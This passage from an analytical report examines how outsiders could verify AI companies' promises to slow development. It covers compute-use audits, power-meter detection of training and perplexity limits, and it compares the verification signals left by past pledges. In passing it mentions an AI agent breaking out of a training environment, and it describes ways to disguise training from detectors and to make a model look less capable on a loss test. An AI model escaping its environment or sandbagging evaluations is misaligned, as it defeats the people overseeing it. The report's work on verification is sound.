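| Its largest planned run was on hold | Nothing, and OpenAI gave neither the run's size nor its original start date |
| Its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses | Nothing |

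Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and other press reports relied on OpenAI's statement, so they do not independently confirm the pause. OpenAI had good reason to look careful after the hack, but its statement is still some evidence, because many employees would have known if the company had invented the pause, and some had already told a reporter about the compute OpenAI had promised its safety team.

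Even if OpenAI did what it described, the pause may not have slowed its research much. The pause covered reinforcement learning but not pretraining, and OpenAI could have used the idle chips for other experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found a huge improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This does not contradict the August statement, because OpenAI never said it had paused pretraining.

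OpenAI later disclosed a second pause, in September, after an AI agent had broken out of a training environment. This one covered both the training and the testing of its strongest models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it paused "at a real competitive cost", which outsiders cannot check either.

Anthropic's slowdown is just as hard to confirm. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If the next model arrives late, outsiders will not be able to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one, because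 they have not seen the original schedule. The 14-day wait would leave no trace outside the company.

### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed in November that companies slow down by moving compute away from capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Companies would show that they had done so by publishing audited accounts of how they use their chips. The method has four steps:

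1. The company logs every job that its chips run, in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). For a research job, the log names the person responsible and points to the code and data. For a customer's request, it identifies the account and the model, and notes whether the company later trains on the exchange.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
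3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each category, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its method, its estimated error rate and short descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it classed as not being capabilities work. A random draw picks these projects, and projects that use more compute are more likely to be picked.
4. An outside auditor checks the published accounts.

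In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. The 66% apparently consists of 64% for the research itself and 2% for customers' requests that the company then trains on. After the company slows down, it uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers. Most of the compute it takes from research therefore goes to work that earns money, which might make the scheme easier for companies to accept.

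Percentages alone can mislead, because a company's total compute may be growing. If it grew 2.5 times a year, as chip sales recently have, 20% of the new total would exceed 66% of the old total after about sixteen months. The accounts would need to include total GPU-hours as well as percentages.

Dean and Larsen, who designed the method, say this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. For example, a company could do research on outside chips that its accounts leave out, or label the research as something else. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. The estimate does not come from an audit of a real company.

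If the 6% refers to total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be spending 26% on capabilities research. That is still far below 66%, so the audit could distinguish a real slowdown from a false one. But for a hypothetical company with 2 million H100-equivalents, 6% would be 120,000, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months at the speed Parshall assumed for secret projects. The audit would therefore work much better for checking a promise to do less research overall than a promise never to train a model above a certain size.

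### Who decides what counts as capabilities research

Classifying the work is probably the hardest step. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard. Their definition would include a lot of safety research. In August, for example, OpenAI said it was improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, to detect unsafe behaviour better. More accurate scoring would probably make the models more useful too, and the company would then have to count the work towards its 20%.

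A strict definition discourages some safety research, while a loose one lets a company relabel capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen prefer the strict one. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use the compute it is still allowed to make its models much more capable.

The company makes the first classification, so the random sample of projects is an important check. Suppose that 10% of the compute a company labelled as other research really went to capabilities. A sample of 30 projects would have a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the company mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45% for one sample and 91% over four fortnightly samples. These figures assume that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from its description, but a company that wanted to cheat would write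 the descriptions carefully.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the accounts in documents where misreporting carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving later to financial reports. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from executives. But Dean and Larsen expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check their own figures much more carefully.

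Commercial secrecy is the other main objection. The published percentages would reveal fairly little to competitors, but the logs would contain the code and data for every experiment, and an auditor could hardly check the classification without reading some of them. Some customers also require that the company keep no record of what they send. Their logs would show how much text the model processed but not the text itself, making it harder for an auditor to tell whether the traffic really came from those customers.

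Anthropic has accepted a similar loss of secrecy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that the company had begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have much the same access as employees. He wants legislation to include such evaluators. They could presumably confirm whether Anthropic had delayed its pretraining or kept to the 14-day wait, but the public would still depend on what they were allowed to publish. For example, a report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is public only in redacted form.

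### What a power meter can show

An auditor who reads a company's logs has to trust that they are complete. A meter on the power cable, outside the company's control, would provide evidence that does not depend on the logs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether such a meter could be used to distinguish training from inference, which means running a trained model, for example to answer customers' questions.

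When many chips train one model together, they all calculate for a moment and then exchange results. They use more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve customers add and drop requests at every step, so their power use varies irregularly.

The frequency at which a training run repeats its steps also drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or for other reasons, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

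In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of measurements, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only one defeated the method, and it required the operator to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute measurements.

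But training a large model takes far longer than five minutes. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

Observing for a whole day also makes false alarms manageable. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false alarm rate of 1% per period would produce nearly three false alarms a day at an honest site. A rate of 0.1% per day would produce one about every three years. The likelihood ratio for an alarm would then be 87% divided by 0.1%, or 870, even against the strongest disguise. If 10% of sites that claimed only to serve customers were secretly training models, an alarm would raise the probability that a particular site was doing so to about 99%.

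These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre's power use, because the researchers had no measurements from a real site with many chips. In the model, one large job uses 90% of the power that goes to AI work. A real site might run several large jobs behind the same meter, or have equipment that smooths its power use to protect the grid, which would also weaken the signal. Other machinery with a regular cycle could also set off an alarm, because the method detects the cycle, not the training itself. The method is not ready to support an accusation until someone has tested it at working data centres.

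The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, so the ordinary electricity records that could help inspectors find hidden sites would not be detailed enough. The company or a government would have to let someone install the meter. The equipment is modest, and the researchers think inspectors could add it to existing data centres.

Even a perfect detector could only partly verify a promise to slow down. It could show that a company was training a model at a site it had declared to be only for serving customers. But a company that has promised to do less research will still train models, and the beat does not show which model it is training or whether the promise allows that training. Reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused, may also be harder to detect than pretraining, because much of it consists of the model attempting tasks, which Dean and Larsen classify as inference.

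A meter would therefore work best with an audit. The company would declare which sites only served customers and which chips were idle, and the meter could check both claims, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. The auditors could then spend their time on the sites where the company was openly doing research.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has suggested limiting how capable models become, instead of how much work goes into them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

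A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the second, and so on for all N tokens. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

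Pachocki also published the scores of OpenAI's own models, although he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural measure to set limits on. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of compute, and a limit on perplexity would cover those improvements, while a limit on GPU-hours would not.

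However, outsiders cannot reproduce the scores. OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Keeping the test text secret makes it less likely that a model saw it in training, but it means that only OpenAI can run the test. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for the companies.

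On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed limits of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin noted, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. If a company announced today that it was observing such a limit, it would be asking the public to believe a number it had calculated itself.

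### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A limit on loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of abilities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan. Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress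 OpenAI made in that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A company could change its training in a way that worsens a model's loss without making the model less capable, and so avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite as soon as a Z appeared in the test text, because it would have given that letter a probability of zero.

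Anyone would notice if a model never used a particular letter, but a company could make a model look less capable in a less obvious way. It could train the model to give certain tokens, which make up 1% of the test text, a probability a million times lower than it otherwise would. The loss would rise by 1% of ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14. That would be a substantial change, since GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's test was about 0.99, yet the model might be almost as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues conclude that skilled auditors would have to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

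Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted. Dean and Larsen's scheme has a similar weakness, since a company could move its compute back to research just as quickly.

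Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing down, but they still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Larsen is not neutral about the alternatives, because he helped design the scheme for auditing compute, but their main argument for the limit does not depend on that scheme. They think people would probably notice the worst cheating, and that companies could then improve the rules.

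Kaplan would keep loss as one measure, but he also wants developers to track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but most would be harder for outsiders to check than loss. To measure how much AI speeds up a company's research, for example, someone would need to know how its researchers spend their time. Embedded evaluators might be able to find out, and they could also recalculate the loss using a test text that the company had never seen.

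## How the signals compare across the cases

Promises to slow down leave outsiders almost nothing to examine, but most of the other promises left evidence that somebody eventually noticed. The table measures delay from the promise until someone publicly pointed to a possible gap. Hidden data centres have no row because no state has yet promised to limit its compute.

| Actor and promise | First signal | Delay until exposure | Reply | Finding |
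|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1969: no nuclear weapons | Purchases abroad whose purpose nobody recognised | 22 years, until the inspections of 1991 | Left its enrichment plants out of its declaration | Broken pledge |
| Iraq, same promise, 2001 | Orders for aluminium tubes | No violation to expose | The tubes were for rockets | False alarm |
| China, April 2018: ban the use of fully autonomous weapons | Air force's announcement of a drone swarm contest | Same day | Still backs a treaty when conditions are "mature" | Loophole |
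| IBM, June 2020: no "general purpose" face recognition | Call for bids for police face matching, April 2022 | 37 months, until the award notice named IBM | The system is not general purpose | Loophole |
| Amazon, June 2020: pause on police use of its face recognition | Justice Department's list of AI uses | 43 months | Denied relaxing the pause | Probably a loophole |
| Unitree, October 2022: no arming of robots | University purchase under a "weapon science" title, December 2022 | 19 months, until state television showed an armed robot dog | Other people added the weapons | Probably diversion |
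| Huawei and Megvii, December 2020 and January 2021: no ethnic labelling | Patent application, public from about January 2020 | None, since the statements answered the exposure | Huawei called its trial "simply a test" | Megvii's denial probably false, but no later breach shown |
| Google, June 2018: no AI for weapons | Edited web page | 6 years 8 months, when Google deleted the promise | Democracies should lead in AI | Withdrawn pledge |
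| OpenAI, until January 2024: no military use | Announcement of work with DARPA, August 2023 | Two days after OpenAI dropped the ban | The new policy was clearer | Withdrawn pledge, apparently with diversion beforehand |
| Elon Musk, March 2023: all laboratories should pause | Company registration in Nevada, 13 days earlier | 23 days | Not known | Conditional pledge, condition never met |
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of compute for safety | Resignations of the team's leaders | 10 months | Did not answer questions | Unsettled, possibly broken |
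| xAI, August 2025: no release of a model above a set score for lying | The model's published score | About a week | The limit did not cover coding models | Broken pledge, fairly clearly |
| OpenAI, August 2026: two-week pause in some training | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Outsiders cannot tell |

The delays are less informative than they look. IBM had no face-matching contract to expose until June 2023, and the Home Office named the company less than a month after signing. Google's delay of almost seven years reflects how long it left its promise in place. Investigators were slowest to use the evidence in Unitree's case. The university's notice dates from two months after the pledge, but American investigators cited it only in 2025.

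Outsiders could establish with some confidence that two pledges had been broken, but industrial records revealed neither breach. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme after a war, and xAI had itself published both the limit and the score that exceeded it. Records were more useful for finding loopholes, probably because a company that thinks a contract is within its promise has little reason to hide the contract.

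### What each signal was worth

Contract notices contributed the most. They revealed IBM's role and Unitree's university customers, and a full contract showed Hikvision's sale of Uyghur detection. Notices often state a purpose, and the company that made the promise can't take them down, because the buyer publishes them. But they appear late in a product's development, and a buyer can easily obscure them. The Wire China found that a signals intelligence unit of the Chinese military in Nanjing had included four Nvidia workstations in a $354,000 building contract, which anyone searching for AI purchases would probably have skipped. Resellers can also hide a supplier, as they did for much of Google's government business.

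Military work may also drop out of the public record once it succeeds. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for the Chinese military's AI contracts and 1,560 that won at least one. They attribute the competition partly to the chance that a company that delivers on a public contract may gain access to invitation-only or sole-source ones. The public notices are therefore better evidence of experiments than of which experiments became programmes.

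Patents were the earliest signal, but nobody drew attention to Huawei's application until about a year after it probably became public. They are also the easiest signal to explain away, as Baidu and Huawei both tried to do, and a company can avoid this signal by not filing.

Job advertisements revealed nothing in any of these cases. Journalists heard about Musk's recruitment from people who knew of it. The lack of evidence from advertisements may reflect investigators' habits more than the signal's value, since few people save advertisements before they disappear. But employers can also easily leave the purpose out of an advertisement.

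Trade records helped to show that goods had been diverted, as with the chips that China recorded as imports from Malaysia but Malaysia did not record as exports. They gave little indication of what goods were for, which is why exporters' governments missed Iraq's programme. They could not have helped to check most of the company promises, because software crosses borders without a customs declaration.

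Companies use brochures and trade-show displays to attract buyers, so these appear before sales and make specific claims about the product. Ziyan's advertisement for autonomous strikes was more explicit than any patent. However, sellers exaggerate, and a company that expects critics to read its brochure can tone it down.

### Pairs of records, and people who talked

Two signals were most convincing together when they measured the same thing and came from independent sources. In Memphis, the permit alone would have suggested that xAI was within its limit on gas turbines, and the aerial photographs alone would not have shown whether the turbines were legal. Similarly, the shape of Iraq's aluminium tubes left two explanations open until inspectors could compare the tubes with the stock that Iraq had declared for rockets. The many reports on Unitree added much less because they drew on the same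 videos and tender notices.

Human sources were more useful than records when the promise concerned work inside an organisation. Six insiders revealed that OpenAI had refused its safety team's requests for compute, and unnamed sources described the Pentagon's experiments with OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Inspectors on a water tower saw Iraq's convoy leaving. Footage was better evidence than a tender notice that someone had put a gun on a Unitree robot, though it could not show who.

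Proposals for inspecting AI also rely on people with inside knowledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests interviewing air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors as well as researchers, since any of them might know of an undeclared site. It says whistleblowers would probably help international inspectors most, because foreigners have few other ways to get such information.

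### What the known cases leave out

The table includes only violations that someone noticed, so it makes detection look easier than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 actors break a promise, and investigators catch 25 of the 50 who leave a contract notice and two of the 50 who don't. Notices would then appear in 25 of the 27 known cases (93%), although only half of all violators left one.

Anyone who learned from those 27 cases would trust an empty search far too much. If 10% of actors are violators and 15% of compliant actors also leave notices, finding no notice should lower the probability of a violation from 10% to about 6%. Using the 93% figure, finding no notice would seem to lower it to 1%.

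The record of false alarms is incomplete too. Investigators who find an innocent explanation for a suspicious contract rarely publish it. The tubes are a famous false alarm because a war followed and several official inquiries examined the evidence. Because the records are incomplete, any detection rate or false alarm rate calculated from the table would be unreliable. Even for smuggled chips, which prosecutors and journalists have pursued closely, Epoch AI had to assume what share of the diversion they had noticed.

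### Narrowing access to Chinese records

Publishers also react to how outsiders use their records. In September 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began to enforce rules requiring reviews of major data exports, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). In March 2023 it told data providers to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to a press report quoted by the newsletter ChinaTalk. The report cited people who had consulted with the Chinese authorities as saying that publications by an American think tank had rattled China's leaders.

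In April 2023, foreign users of CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, lost access to theses, conference papers, census data and statistical yearbooks. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reported limits on offshore access to the financial database Wind and the company databases Qichacha and TianYanCha. Qichacha began to ask for a Chinese phone number, which foreigners can rarely get.

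Losing the company databases may harm this kind of investigation the most. McFaul and colleagues used business registrations to find suppliers' parent companies, and still described Chinese ownership as notoriously opaque. Without registrations, an investigator is more likely to mistake a supplier for another company with the same name or to miss that two suppliers have the same owner. Theses matter because they can describe a university laboratory's work in more detail than a contract notice.

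Chinese officials seem to share the investigators' view that weak traces can reveal more when combined. In a 2022 policy document, China's cabinet called for preventing leaks of state secrets "caused by data aggregation" (Brussee 2026, *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*). In November 2025, Brussee tested whether all 13,508 official Chinese government websites would open over home internet connections in 14 places. From Shanghai, 91% opened, compared with about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan and slightly less than half from everywhere else.

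Only about 10% of the sites deliberately blocked foreigners. Most of the other failures were time-outs, which Brussee attributes largely to poor connections into China. He found no sign of a single national strategy. Beijing penalises local officials if their websites leak secrets or cause a scandal, but it does not test whether the sites open abroad, so blocking foreigners is an easy precaution. An investigator who can't open a Chinese procurement page should not assume that anyone is hiding something. The United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some government and military sites.

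Some information has also disappeared for Chinese readers. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, found that the cabinet published 88% of its top-level documents in 2015 but 68% in 2022. Restrictions seemed to be growing fastest in technology policy. After foreign researchers used census data as evidence of abuses in Xinjiang, at least three local governments there removed reports and then reposted them without the sensitive parts, which is harder to notice than a missing document.

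Military sources have become harder to access too. Exovera, a research firm that studies the Chinese military, reported in *PLA Service and Theater Command Articles Published in January 2025* (2025) that several links on Chinese military websites had stopped working. Probasco and colleagues give no references for the individual procurement requests they quote, partly because the originals are offline and partly because they are sensitive. Readers have to trust the quotations or ask the researchers.

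Some of the records are still accessible. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick still drew on Chinese military procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Researchers can sometimes get round the blocks by using a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in China, or by buying restricted files from online sellers. The revised anti-espionage law makes both methods riskier. Victor Shih, who directs a China research centre at the University of California San Diego, told The China Project that even using publicly available information could now count as a national security violation. If the authorities apply the law that way, some of these records are no longer public signals in the strict sense, because outsiders cannot lawfully collect them.

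Researchers at Georgetown University argued in TIME that China's data restrictions would hurt China, because analysts with less data tend to assume the worst. They cited Iraq's aluminium tubes as a case where policymakers relied on too little evidence. The researchers depend on the data themselves, but their argument is plausible. The restrictions are weak evidence of whether China is breaking any particular promise, since a government that dislikes foreign scrutiny would impose them even if it were keeping its promises.

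### Firms, states and work that nobody sells

A firm usually cannot control the records that expose it. The Home Office published IBM's contract, the Justice Department listed Amazon's product, and a stock exchange required Unitree to describe its business. A state can classify its own contracts, restrict the databases and forbid its suppliers to talk, but secrecy makes it harder to reach new suppliers. Probasco and colleagues think the Chinese military wrote such explicit requests to attract commercial companies that had not worked with it before.

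Whether anyone sells the result matters at least as much. A product's buyers keep records, which they may publish, and can test what it does. Research inside a company has no buyers to do this. In the table, the only two promises that remain unsettled are the two about OpenAI's internal work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that open sources could reveal forbidden AI through its economic, scientific or military effects. Those effects might eventually expose secret research, but only after somebody had used the results.

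### Borrowing from anti-money-laundering controls

The forum proposal is to link building permits, job advertisements, server shipments, electricity use and company registrations to find hidden data centres, the way banks look for money launderers. Its author has not tested it, but the banking system it copies has a long record.

US banks, casinos and other businesses must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million such reports. People under investigation in the five FBI programmes it lists appeared in about 20,000 of them, or 0.4%. Other agencies use the reports too, so the useful share is higher, but most reports probably never contribute to a case.

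The reports help mainly when investigators already have a suspect. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax service's criminal investigators opened that year, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing under the bank reporting law, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that heavy fines can make banks report too much for fear of missing something, which can make the reports less informative.

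A system for verifying AI restraint would face the same trade-off between missing secret projects and visiting innocent sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it uses four kinds of record, each of which flags 60% of secret sites and 15% of innocent ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If inspectors visited every site with at least one flag, they would find 97% of the secret projects but also visit about 240 innocent sites. Requiring two flags would find 82% and lead to about 55 visits to innocent sites. Requiring three would find only 48%, with about six such visits.

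Fifty-five wasted visits would be manageable. But if the two-flag rule were applied to all but the smallest data centres, of which there are perhaps 30,000, it would lead to inspections of about 3,300 sites that had broken no rules. The system would therefore suit an agreement that limited only very large training runs.

The calculation also treats the four records as independent, which is wrong for legitimate sites. Anyone who builds an ordinary data centre needs a permit, hires technicians, buys servers and uses a lot of electricity, so all four flags would appear together. The combined system would be good at finding data centres, but it could not distinguish a secret one from a commercial one without a list of declared sites. With that list, a large undeclared site would deserve a visit even if only one record pointed to it.

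A state hiding its own project could also suppress several signals at once. It could withhold the permit and the electricity data, and it might be able to power the project without the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

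The main difference from banking is that the law requires banks to report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties under that law in fiscal 2025. The forum proposal would use only open sources, which a careful violator can avoid. Copying two parts of the banking system might therefore be more useful than collecting everything.

FinCEN and the US Commerce Department issued targeted alerts telling banks how to recognise attempts to evade export controls on Russia. FinCEN later identified 333 reports that mentioned the alerts, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. The Commerce Department used such reports to open investigations and blacklist companies, an official said in a statement published by FinCEN. The same method could apply to restricted AI chips without a new kind of reporting system.

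Investigators can also ask about particular suspects. FinCEN can send suspects' names to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, which then search their accounts. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses. An AI inspectorate with similar powers could ask chip distributors, electricity companies and cloud providers whether they did business with a particular company. This would produce far fewer false alarms than searching everyone's records, but somebody would first have to suspect the company.
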